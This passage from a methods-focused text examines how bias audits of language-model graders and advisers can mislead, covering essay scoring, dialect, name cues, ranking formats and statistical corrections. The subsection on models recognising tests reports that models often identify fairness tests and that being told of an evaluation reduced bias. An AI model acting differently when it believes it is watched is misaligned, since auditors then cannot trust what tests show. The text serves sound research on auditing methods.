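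Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o score the PERSUADE essays in one session and guess each writer's background in another. They found that its scoring error for non-native writers was larger when it correctly recognised them as non-native. The table regroups the average errors implied by their regression according to the model's guess, and counts the roughly 1 per cent of "uncertain" answers as wrong guesses.

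| Writer | Model guessed native | Model guessed non-native |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Non-native speaker | 0.37 | 0.71 |

The model's average grading error was 0.71 points on a six-point scale for non-native writers it recognised as non-native, and 0.37 for non-native writers it took for native speakers. The error was also larger for native speakers it took for non-native, so it depended partly on how the essay read, regardless of the writer's background.

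This doesn't show that recognising a writer caused the error. The researchers could not randomise which writers the model recognised, and an essay full of unusual phrases may be both easier to recognise and harder to score. It is also unclear whether the errors helped or hurt the recognised writers. Some of the average errors for single topics are negative, so the errors must be signed differences, but the paper doesn't specify whether a positive error means that the model scored above or below the human raters.

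Johnson and Zhang, of the testing organisation ETS, had earlier tested GPT-4o for differences by race, and The Hechinger Report described the results in 2024. The model scored 13,121 PERSUADE essays without being given the writers' identities. Its average score was 2.8 out of 6, compared with 3.7 from human raters. The model scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than the human raters did, and White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower.

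The extra loss may come from how the model used the scale. Human raters gave the top score 732 times, and the model gave it only three times. If each extra point from the human raters added only two thirds of a point to the model's score, regardless of who wrote the essay, the model would compress the differences between groups. Asian American students averaged 4.3 with the human raters, 0.6 above the overall average, so the model would score them 0.4 above its own average of 2.8, which gives the 3.2 they received.

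By the same rule, groups with lower human scores should lose less. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, report that human raters scored Black students in this collection below White students on average. The equal losses of 0.9 for Black and White students may therefore mean the model was slightly harsher on Black students than its use of the scale would explain.

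### Equal human scores, unequal essays

Comparing only students with the same human score is one way to handle a compressed scale. Kwako and Ormerod did this with XLNet, an older language model that they trained to reproduce the human scores. XLNet scored Black students 0.07 standard deviations below White students with the same human score, and girls 0.06 above boys with the same human score.

Two students from different groups who both scored a 3 are not a matched pair, because they wrote different essays. Comparing them is valid only if a 3 reflects the same essay quality in both groups, an assumption that a matched pair doesn't need, whatever grade the essay deserves.

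Chance error in the human scores is enough to break that assumption, as it did for Dutch pupils with equal test scores. If chance made up a quarter of the variation within each group, and the groups' true averages differed by 0.3 standard deviations, a perfectly accurate model would show a gap of about 0.075, as large as the one between Black and White students. Chance error would also make the model appear to widen the gaps already in the human scores, the pattern Kwako and Ormerod found.

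If the human scores are biased, the comparison can lead to the wrong conclusion. For example, if raters take half a point off every essay by a non-native writer, one they scored 3 deserves a 3.5.

| Writer | Deserved score | Human score | Fair model | Model that copies the raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Non-native speaker | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

When compared with the human raters' scores, the fair model appears to favour non-native writers by half a point, while the model that has learned the raters' bias appears unbiased. Kwako and Ormerod therefore claim only that XLNet is biased relative to the human raters, and accept that it could be fairer than the raters.

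Coarse scores cause a similar difficulty. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on human-scored essays to mark 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The public data give only a low, medium or high band for each essay. Within the same band, the model scored speakers of four European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean, on a scale of 0 to 5.

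The medium band covers human scores of 2.5, 3 and 3.5. If one group's essays in that band split 20, 30 and 50 per cent across those scores, and another's split 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the averages would be 3.15 and 2.85. An accurate model would show a gap of 0.30 without any bias. Gayed says the data can't show whether the gap reflects bias or real differences in quality.

The published figures favour real differences in essay quality, at least as the human raters judged it. If the bands hide such differences, the languages with the largest shares of high-band essays should also have better essays within each band. By a rough calculation, the rank correlation between a language's share of high-band essays and how high the model scored its essays within their bands is 0.96. Hindi speakers fit this pattern better than they fit a preference for Europeans, because they had the second-largest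 share of high-band essays and the model scored them well above average within their bands. But the correlation would look much the same if the human raters had preferred certain styles and the model had learned that preference. Using the original TOEFL scores would avoid the coarse bands but would not rule out this explanation.

### Does style belong to the grade?

Even with perfect human scores, an auditor would have to decide whether a penalty for style is unfair, which depends on what the test is supposed to measure. A correct explanation of photosynthesis in clumsy English deserves full marks on a science test. But grammar and register are part of what a writing test measures, so a model that ignored them would grade it inaccurately.

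Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a scoring system designed to disregard writing quality. It marks short answers about dilemmas at work or in class, such as how two friends should settle a dispute over a group project. The researchers, who work for the company that developed the system, added random typing errors to 545 real answers. With errors in 30 per cent of the characters, the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98 out of 5. It fell to 2.24 at 40 per cent, which left the text close to unreadable.

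This shows that a model-based grader can largely ignore spelling, although Llama and Qwen did not when instructed to. The grader's design may explain the difference. Walsh and Ivan use GPT-5 models to check an answer for particular behaviours, such as proposing a way to resolve a conflict, and a separate formula calculates the score from the results. Random typos are also a less demanding test than slang or dialect, because they don't suggest any particular group of people.

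A model may also lower a score because it misinterprets the answer. Hardy points out that a person can often decipher a young child's phonetic spelling when a model can't. The child loses marks whether or not the model associates the spelling with a group, but the remedies differ. Improving the model's comprehension would help with misunderstood spelling but not with a bias against slang.

Rewriting an essay in another style can also change its quality, which the experiment is supposed to hold constant. An informal version that replaces "studies suggest" with "everyone knows" loses a reference to evidence as well as the formal tone. Jadhav and colleagues describe no independent check that their rewritten essays were as well argued as the originals. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked theirs with automatic measures of meaning. The cautious versions, which the models marked down, matched the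 originals least closely.

An auditor could ask people who haven't seen the originals to list the claims and evidence in each version. If the lists match, a lower content score for one version is hard to defend. Asking the same people for an overall grade would be less useful, since they may penalize slang as much as the model does.

Some penalty for errors is legitimate in a writing test, so a fairer check for bias is whether the model penalizes equally serious errors equally. Teachers could first identify two sets of errors that they rate as equally serious, one typical of Spanish speakers and the other typical of native English speakers. The auditor would then add each set to a separate copy of the same essay. A larger penalty for the copy with the Spanish speakers' errors would be evidence of bias, even though both copies deserved to lose marks.

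### Four varieties of English

Deciding what to grade is harder when a student writes in dialect, because the student is following the dialect's own consistent grammar rather than making random mistakes. A teacher may still reasonably ask for standard English in a formal essay.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested whether models judge people by dialect when the meaning stays the same. They used 260 sentences, each in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open models received each sentence as the words of a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. The researchers then measured how probable the models made adjectives such as "reliable" and "shady":

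q = ln P(adjective | dialect) − ln P(adjective | Standard American English)

P is the probability of the adjective, adjusted for its length. A q of 0.18, for example, means the adjective was about 20 per cent more probable after the dialect version.

Negative adjectives were more likely for African American Vernacular English (an average q of 0.15) and Nigerian Pidgin (0.12), and less likely for Nigerian Standard English (−0.17). Abdullah and Orji conclude that prestige matters as well as race or nationality, because the two Nigerian varieties were treated in opposite ways.

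Formality as well as dialect may explain differences in how the models judged the sentences, so Orji's claim that any difference "has to come from the dialect and nothing else", quoted in the university's November announcement, Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), is too strong. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and although two native speakers approved them, the standard ones may be more formal than the American sentences, which were equivalents of tweets. Nigerian Standard English was the most predictable of the four varieties for the ten models, which would fit a more formal style. Its advantage could therefore come from the penalty for informal writing.

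The effects are also small. Dialect shifted the adjectives' probabilities only 3 to 51 per cent more than trivial differences did, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Some opposites rose together, such as "loud" and "quiet" for roommates who wrote Nigerian Pidgin. That looks more like a general reaction to unfamiliar text than a stereotype, though the rise of "corrupt" for tenants who wrote Nigerian Pidgin is harder to explain that way.

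None of this involved a grade, and Abdullah and Orji note that such probabilities have been a poor guide to what models do in practice. Other experiments tested something closer to a decision. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found that models tended to recommend occupations associated with less education to people who wrote in dialect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), the model gave African American Vernacular English tweets lower ratings for positive traits such as intelligence, even when it rated one tweet at a time.

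But the penalty may vary with the kind of work. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) examined reward models, which score other models' answers during training, a task much like marking. Each scored standard English higher on some tasks and African American Vernacular English higher on others, so an audit of essay marking can't establish how the same model would treat dialect in a science answer.

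## Names, labels and dialect as signals of the same group

A researcher who wants to know whether a model treats Black students differently can put a name on the essay, state the student's race or rewrite the essay in dialect. If each cue conveyed only that the student was Black, they should all produce much the same result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts and found that the estimated gap between Black and White users changed in size, and sometimes in direction, with the cue.

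The prompts asked for advice rather than grades, and the models could answer only with yes, no or a number, so the results cover neither grading nor tone.

### One question, four kinds of cue

The users in the prompts asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request, or whether something that had happened to them was illegal. The researchers chose questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender. They began with 14,440 prompts without cues, then added four types of cue.

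| Cue | How the prompt signalled a Black user |
|---|---|
| Name | A memory note, such as "User name is Tyrone" |
| Stated label | A memory note, such as "User is a Black male" |
| Earlier conversation | A Black American's previous exchange with a chatbot, placed before the question |
| Dialect | The question itself, rewritten in African American Vernacular English |

The names came from three published lists, each with 50 names for every combination of race and gender. The researchers also used names, labels and conversations to signal that a user was White. For dialect, they compared against the original question in standard English, because a distinctively White dialect would also suggest a region or a social class. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, the open model OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced.

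### How similar were the shifts?

For each prompt, the researchers calculated how much a cue shifted the average answer compared with the same prompt without a cue. If Black names raised the share of "yes" answers from 70 to 80 per cent for weight loss and lowered it from 60 to 55 per cent for tremors, the shifts would be +0.10 and −0.05. They then correlated the shifts from different cues across all prompts. A correlation of 1 means two cues moved the answers up and down in the same pattern, and 0 means the patterns were unrelated.

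| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black and White users, same type of cue | 0.98 |
| Same group, different types of cue | 0.66 |
| Same group, different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same group, names and stated labels | 0.84 |
| Black users, dialect and the other cues | 0.49 |

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that how a prompt signals identity affects the answers more than which group it signals. That is probably right, but the correlations make the difference look larger than it is, because some of that difference would appear even if the models ignored every cue.

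The researchers ran each prompt without a cue three times on the two open models and only once on GPT-5.2, so the baseline, which is the average of those answers, contains a good deal of chance variation. They subtracted the same baseline from the answers under every cue. This is a problem because if a prompt's baseline was low by chance, its shifts under all the cues look too high, which makes them correlate.

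Suppose the cues have no effect and the baseline has a chance variance of σ². The average over 100 Black names has almost no chance variation of its own, and neither does the average over 100 White names. Both sets of shifts are then nearly pure baseline error, and their correlation is close to 1. Dialect has only one version of each prompt, so its average varies as much as the baseline. Its correlation with the shifts for names would be

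σ² / (σ × √(2σ²)) = 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The actual figure for dialect, 0.49, is lower than this, so the cues seem to change the answers in different ways. But the 0.98 is weak evidence that the models treated Black and White users alike. Separate baseline runs for each cue would remove the shared error.

### When the direction of bias depends on the cue

The estimates of bias are easier to interpret because most of them compare Black and White users directly, without the baseline. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so a ratio of 1 means no gap. The table gives the lowest and highest ratios across the cues.

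| Model | Advised to see a doctor | Told the treatment was illegal | Recommended salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.993 to 1.077 | 0.959 to 1.024 | 0.999 to 1.018 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 to 1.025 | 0.950 to 1.000 | 0.994 to 1.015 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.001 to 1.075 | 0.984 to 1.063 | 0.920 to 1.006 |

GPT-5.2 was 4 per cent less likely to tell Black users than White users that their treatment was illegal when one cue signalled race, and 2 per cent more likely when another cue did. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two race cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. This was also true of gender cues in eight of the nine combinations.

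Many of these reversals are too small to matter. With so many prompts, even a ratio of 0.999 can differ significantly from 1.018. The race gap exceeded 1 per cent in both directions in only three of the nine combinations.

The researchers also compared each cue's conclusion with the one most cues supported. The two differed 32.4 per cent of the time for race and 22.6 per cent for gender. Tonneau and colleagues describe this as how often an audit with a single cue would get the direction of the gap wrong, but their categories include "no gap", so some of the disagreements are between a gap and none. The majority is also weighted towards names. Three of the seven or eight cues were lists of names, which gave nearly identical results, so names were bound to agree with the majority more often than dialect did.

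The format of the cue made more difference than race. In a check on a smaller set of prompts, GPT-5.2's average recommended salary ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 depending on the format, a difference of about 15 per cent. Its largest salary gap between Black and White users was under 2 per cent. An audit that used a name to signal one student's group and a label to signal another's would therefore mostly measure the effect of the format.

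### Weak signals and extra baggage

Tonneau and colleagues offer two explanations for these differences. One is that some cues barely signal race to a model. They gave the models the same prompts and asked each model to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a Black cue for which each model answered "Black".

| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B |
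|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 99.3 | 99.4 | 65.1 |
| Names, depending on the list | 8.6 to 35.6 | 4.7 to 11.2 | 0 |
| Dialect | 9.7 | 14.5 | 0 |
| Earlier conversation | 0.2 | 0.1 to 1.7 | 0 |

Although instructed to guess even when the evidence was weak, the models seldom linked the names with Black users. A name-swap audit that finds no gap may therefore show only that the names failed to signal race. The same weak signal could also explain why names changed the comments less than labels did in the Stanford audit. However, a model's answer to a direct question about race may not reveal what influences its advice.

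The other explanation is that cues change more than the user's apparent race. Earlier conversations raised the reading level of the prompts by about five school grades, while dialect lowered it by two thirds of a grade. In a regression, reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, and the model's guess about race did so in seven. GPT-5.2, for example, recommended about $1,240 more when it had guessed that the user was Black rather than White. These comparisons are not randomised, and the models guessed "Black" mainly when a label identified the user as Black, so it is hard to separate the effect of the guess from that of the label.

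OLMo2-7B provides clearer evidence that a cue can change a model's output without signalling race. It never classified a user as Black because of dialect, but it recommended salaries 8 per cent lower to users who wrote in dialect. It may have been reacting to informal or unfamiliar English, which may also explain the results of the dialect experiments described earlier.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares six types of cue and also finds that the results depend on which type the researcher uses. According to Tonneau and colleagues, it covers open-ended answers, which are closer to essay comments than yes-or-no answers are.

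### What a name signals besides race

Researchers who study people faced this problem before language models existed. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 Americans which race or ethnicity they associated with various names. He chose the names from New York birth records, which also gave the mothers' education. Children named DaQuan and children named Jabari were equally likely to have Black mothers, about 92 per cent in each case. But 13 per cent of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 57 per cent of the Jabaris'.

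Class affected whether people recognised a name as Black. People recognised 91.8 per cent of the time for names typical of the least educated Black mothers and 59.5 per cent of the time for names typical of the most educated. Surnames also affected recognition of Black first names, which was 75.0 per cent without a surname, 82.5 per cent with a typically Black surname and 66.5 per cent with a typically White one.

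When some graders don't recognise a name as Black, an experiment can understate discrimination. Suppose graders take 0.30 points off an essay whenever they think the student is Black. If 91.8 per cent of them recognise the names as Black, the average penalty is about 0.28 points. If only 59.5 per cent do, it is about 0.18 points, although the graders are equally biased. Gaddis suggests that this may explain why one hiring experiment that paired ordinary first names with Black surnames found no discrimination when similar experiments did.

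Names like DaQuan signal race more strongly, but they also suggest a poorer family. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected 151,899 judgements of 1,000 full names from 11,530 people. On average, respondents expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and lower incomes than people with White names. In one survey, they still placed people with Black names in a lower social class after reading that the person had a state university degree. An Ivy League degree greatly narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* makes the similar point that racially distinctive names may signal socioeconomic status directly, citing Elder and Hayes (2023), whose list of names Tonneau and colleagues used.

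By contrast, Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred social class from the names on the résumés. Both findings could be right. Crabtree and colleagues asked people directly about class, which may have prompted them to think about it, whereas employers could read about an applicant's education and work history. An essay usually contains less information about the writer's background, so a grader has more reason to infer class from the name.

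Names can also suggest age, religion or foreign origin. For Black women, the lists Tonneau and colleagues used include Bessie, Fannie and Mamie, which would be surprising names for eighth-graders today. Mamadou and Ibrahima, listed for Black men, suggest West African families, while Shlomo and Stavros, listed for White men, suggest Jewish and Greek families. A difference in results between two such lists might therefore have little to do with being Black or White in America.

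A name-swap experiment therefore estimates the effect of the name, including everything it suggests. A school needs that estimate to predict how a grader will treat a student called DaQuan, but the estimate can't by itself show that race alone caused the difference. To show that, a researcher would have to vary race and class separately, as in these invented average scores.

| Name suggests | Lower social class | Higher social class |
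|---|---|---|
| Black student | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| White student | 3.4 | 3.7 |

An audit that compared only lower-class Black names with higher-class White names would find a gap of 0.5 points. In the full table, 0.2 of this gap is associated with race and 0.3 with class. In real results, the race gap in the second column would be smaller because graders recognise names like Jabari as Black less often. Estimating these effects also requires many names for each group.

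### Keeping other beliefs equal

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) state in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that an experiment can show the effect of one attribute only if changing the description of that attribute does not change what people believe about other background facts. A name can violate this condition. In their example from international relations, calling an imaginary country a democracy also changes people's beliefs about where it is, so any difference in attitudes toward it could be a response to its location.

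In a grading experiment, both students submit the same essay, but the grader can still form different beliefs about their family, school or first language. To reduce these differences, the prompt could state background facts, such as that both students attend the same suburban school and have parents with degrees. Dafoe and colleagues found that this reduces differences in beliefs about the stated facts and closely related ones, but that differences in other beliefs remain. The survey with university degrees shows that even a closely related fact can leave a gap.

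Scenarios in which chance determines the attribute worked better, though they introduce complications of their own. If a country became a democracy because of a chance event, knowing that it is a democracy reveals less about its history or location. No comparable event determines a student's race, and some scholars doubt that changing race alone makes sense even in theory.

### Can anyone change race alone?

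An experiment estimates the effect of a cause by changing that cause and holding everything else fixed. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* explains that it is doubtful whether any change could alter a person's race and nothing else. If a Black student had been White from birth, they might have grown up in a different neighbourhood, attended a different school and written a different essay.

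The statisticians Greiner and Rubin avoid this problem by studying the decision-maker. A researcher can't change a student's race, but can change the race a grader perceives, and can do so after the student has written the essay. People usually interpret name-swap experiments this way.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that this only moves the problem into the grader's mind. In her view, which most social scientists share, race is a set of social meanings and relations that grew out of slavery, segregation and other institutions, not a physical trait. Those meanings affect how people interpret everything else about a person. An employer may value the same high-school diploma less when a Black applicant holds it, because segregation left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools.

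A researcher could try to cancel out these differences by adding information such as the school and test scores. Kohler-Hausmann argues that if this succeeded completely, only an outward sign of race, such as skin colour or a name, would remain. Disliking that sign alone would be irrational, like disliking freckles, but it is not what people mean by racial discrimination.

She accepts that experiments of this kind can provide evidence of discrimination, but thinks that this depends on a moral judgement as well as a causal estimate. "Discrimination" both describes an action and condemns it, as "cowardice" does. When employers prefer Greg to Jamal, most people see discrimination because they already believe that applicants with the same qualifications deserve equal treatment. If an employer rejected a man who came to an interview in a skirt and hired a woman in the same skirt, people would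 disagree about whether that was discrimination, even though the researcher had held the clothes constant.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, are more optimistic about separating the parts of race. Their article predates Kohler-Hausmann's and answers an older objection, that researchers can't study the effects of a characteristic nobody can change. They treat race as a bundle of elements, including skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and social status. Some of these can change, so a researcher can expose people to one element, such as a name, or study how an element varies within a group. They also point out that the researcher controls only the signal, not what the other person perceives. The models that rarely linked Black names with Black users illustrate this difference.

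Kohler-Hausmann replies that the elements may not have separate, stable effects, because each gets its meaning from the others. An audit can test part of this objection. Suppose a Black name lowers an essay's score by 0.1 points when the essay is in standard English and by 0.4 when it is in dialect. The effect of the name then depends on the dialect. An experiment that varies both can measure by how much, but it can't determine which of these differences are wrong.

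The table shows how each view would interpret an essay that scores 0.2 points lower under a Black name.

| View | What the researcher changed | What the gap shows |
|---|---|---|
| Greiner and Rubin | The race that the grader perceives | The effect of perceived race, provided the name changes nothing else |
| Sen and Wasow | One element of race | The effect of that name, which may differ from the effect of dialect or a label |
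| Kohler-Hausmann | The social meaning of the student and the work | Discrimination, if the two students deserved the same score |

All of these views accept that the name caused the gap. A gap in scores is also fairly easy to judge morally, because a mark is supposed to describe the essay, and the essay is the same. Differences in comments are harder to judge, because the name can change how a sentence reads. "My ancestors were enslaved" may be family history under one name and seem like a mistake under another, so a question about it may be tactless in the first case and reasonable in the second. An auditor has to decide which essays make sense under both names before treating a difference in the comments as bias.

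The views differ most when names that signal the same race receive different scores. Suppose a grader gives the same essays equal scores under the names Jabari and Connor but lower scores under the name DaQuan. Someone who separates race from class could conclude that the grader is biased against poor students. Kohler-Hausmann's account suggests that this conclusion is too quick, because the association between being Black and being poor is part of what race means in the United States. The experiment can't settle that disagreement, but reporting only an average for "Black names" would hide the difference between Jabari and DaQuan.

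## When the audit's format and noise produce the result

An auditor can choose names well and still report a bias that the model doesn't have, or miss one that it does. The format of the question, the order of the candidates and the model's own random variation can each produce a gap between the results for two names.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), the charity experiment mentioned earlier, had 14 models judge invented appeals for help with medical, housing or education costs, using names to signal each claimant's race and gender. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones and Asian claimants 0.05 points higher. When the models ranked several appeals in one prompt, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind White ones, and there was no gap between Black and White claimants. An auditor who used only one format could have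 concluded that the models favoured Asian claimants or that they discriminated against them, depending on the format.

### Rating, deciding and ranking

For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Siddharth Vohra and Manikandan Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each field had 12 invented applications, each presented under all 40 names that Lukk had used.

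The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them (such as whether to shortlist a candidate) and ranked four applications in one prompt. The table compares Black with White names in hiring. Positive figures mean the models favoured Black names.

| Format | Gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
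| Ranking | 0.03 places | −0.15 to 0.20 |

A yes-or-no decision, like a whole-number score, can hide a small bias except in borderline cases. The interval is so narrow that each application probably received the same decision under nearly every name. A five-point rating can show smaller shifts. Ranking compares the names directly, but its estimate was the least precise of the three.

The main test was whether the gap between Black and White names in hiring differed between rating and ranking. It changed by only 0.01 standard deviations, but the confidence interval of −0.15 to 0.17 includes a reversal as large as Lukk's.

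### Why identical candidates tie

In some of the rankings, the four applications were identical except for the names, one from each racial group. The models gave all four the same rank every time. They also tied every time when the names came from a single group and the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The instructions allowed equal ranks, which are the correct answer for identical applications, so the ties are not evidence of how the models respond to race, whether they are fair or hiding their preferences in an obvious test.

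Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of applications that differed in quality. They rotated the names so that every group had equally good applications overall, as in this simplified version.

| Ranking | Best application | Second | Third | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| 2 | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
| 3 | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
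| 4 | Asian | White | Black | Hispanic |

If the names have no effect, each group's average rank over the four rankings is 2.5. A group with a worse average was ranked lower because of its names, though no single ranking could show this.

When Lukk's models divided $10,000 among claimants whose appeals differed only in the name, most models split the money evenly almost every time, and the average racial gap was $36. When the appeals themselves differed, the average gap was $121. Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate bias. That may be true, but both averages ignore the direction of each model's gap, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. Chance gaps can also be larger when the appeals differ, because the models stop splitting the money evenly.

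Forbidding ties can also make a small gap look large. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, had nine open models choose between résumés whose descriptions of activities and interests suggested different ethnic backgrounds. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the models declared a tie in at least 94 per cent of comparisons. When the researchers forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly chose the first résumé, and minority candidates appeared to be only 0.39 times as likely to win as Anglo ones. Yet when the models scored the résumés out of 100, the gap was less than 0.13 points.

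Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious. It could also reflect a very slight preference, because a forced choice records which option was preferred but not how strongly. Either way, 0.39 greatly exaggerates the difference.

The order of candidates had an effect even when ties were allowed. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the first candidate in the prompt gained 0.11 places, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. That was about twice the largest demographic effect in the same rankings, though the difference could easily be due to chance. It was also more than the 0.067 places that Asian claimants lost in Lukk's experiment, so an audit that always listed White candidates first could find such a penalty even if the model had no racial bias. Rotating the order removes this problem from an audit, but a teacher who pastes a whole class's essays into one prompt may still give the first student an advantage.

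### Models that recognise a test

Vohra and Ravikiran also showed models their earlier requests in a fresh session and asked what the requests were for. The table gives the percentage of rankings that the models described as a test of fairness or bias, first when they chose from a list of answers and then when they answered in their own words.

| What differed between the four candidates | From a list (%) | In own words (%) |
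|---|---|---|
| Only the names, from different racial groups | 100 | 89 |
| Only a hobby or neighbourhood | 100 | 89 |
| Quality of application, and names from different racial groups | 70 | 2 |
| Quality of application, with all names from one group | 74 | 5 |

Answers chosen from a list are a poor guide to whether models recognise a test, because models chose "a test of fairness" for 74 per cent of rankings that contained no racial contrast. Offering that answer seems to have suggested it. Answers in the models' own words are more informative, and they show that models usually recognise a test when the candidates are identical but rarely when they differ.

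Recognising a test could change a model's behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in a donation task, but that bias came from the models' own values and didn't involve demographic groups. Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings can't show whether recognising a test affects racial bias, because the models recognised the tests mainly when the candidates were identical and should have tied anyway.

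Matched pairs of essays are less prone to this problem because each session contains only one essay and one name. Models that had seen only one application never described the request in their own words as a fairness test. A prompt that states a student's race for no apparent reason may be easier to recognise as one.

### Thirty-six comparisons

The audit had 36 planned comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female names in three fields and three formats. If names had no effect, the chance of at least one false positive in that many independent tests at the 5 per cent level would be 84 per cent.

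Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, the next with twice that, and so on. The largest p-value below its threshold counts as significant, as do all the smaller ones. None of the 36 p-values was below its threshold.

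This doesn't show that all 36 differences were zero. In lending, applications with Black names scored 0.045 points higher than those with White names, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074. A rough calculation gives a p-value of 0.0025, which would be convincing for a single planned test but is above the threshold of 0.0014. The gap in hiring was almost the same size, and both gaps are in the direction that Lukk and Gaebler and colleagues found. A small advantage for Black names in ratings is therefore quite plausible, and Vohra and Ravikiran accept that readers could interpret the results this way. An advantage of 0.047 points is equivalent to one extra point for about one applicant in 21.

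### What a null result rules out

An equivalence test shows whether the data rule out a difference of a given size. The auditor fixes a margin in advance and checks whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between minus and plus that margin. Vohra and Ravikiran used the gaps Lukk had found as their margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings.

For hiring ratings, the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.084, which is within the margin. It also excludes zero, so the most likely interpretation is that the names had some effect, but a smaller one than in Lukk's experiment.

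The first set of hiring rankings was too small to exclude a gap of 0.067 places. The researchers then collected four times as many new rankings, which reduced the largest gap compatible with the data from 0.174 places to 0.052. They decided to collect more after seeing the first result, but they had fixed the 0.067-place margin before collecting the new data.

They did not extend the rankings in lending and triage, where the audit could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.13 and 0.23 places, respectively. Those gaps are about 2 and 3.5 times the penalty in question, so a penalty could still exist in those fields. Equivalence also depends on the margin, and a gap smaller than Lukk's is not necessarily harmless.

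Another way to check an audit's sensitivity is to plant disparities in its data. The researchers added gaps of known size to the triage rankings and reran the analysis.

| Planted gap | Measured gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly found the two larger gaps but could not distinguish the smaller ones from zero, and the smaller ones are close to the size in dispute. The check also tests only the statistics, because the researchers altered the rankings and not the applications, so it can't show whether the models connected the names with race.

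The reversal between formats may be specific to Lukk's materials. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the original charity appeals to their five models, both effects were in the same direction as before, but neither was statistically significant. Lukk's ban on ties in the rankings could also have contributed to the reversal.

### A gap created by the schedule

The same audit contains an example of how a false result can arise. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for rating job applications to check whether the wording affected the gap between Black and White names. With one new wording, Black names appeared to lose 0.32 points, with an interval from −0.42 to −0.22. This gap was seven times the one in the main experiment and in the opposite direction.

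The result came from how names were paired with applications, not from the wording. The main experiment showed every application under every name, but the smaller test used only some of the combinations, and in those the Black names were paired with weaker applications. With the original wording, the applications shown under Black names in this test averaged ratings of 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those shown under White names.

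This mistake is easy to make. Suppose a program steps through a list of 12 applications and a list of 40 names together, restarting each list when it ends. The first application gets names 1, 13, 25, 37, 9 and so on, which are all one more than a multiple of four. If the names repeat in the order White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, the first application always gets a White name. The schedule looks thorough because it uses every application and every name equally often.

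When the researchers compared Black and White names on the same applications, the new wording had an effect of only −0.01 points. They repeated the test with equal numbers of names from each group on every application, and the effect was 0.01 points. More data from the faulty schedule would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. In Hanna and Linden's experiment, a smaller chance imbalance between exams accounted for much of the apparent caste penalty.

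### Answers that change on a rerun

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether models undertreat pain in minority patients, as American doctors do on average. The models read descriptions of patients, assessed their pain and decided whether to recommend opioids. The study varied each patient's race and sex through either a label or a name.

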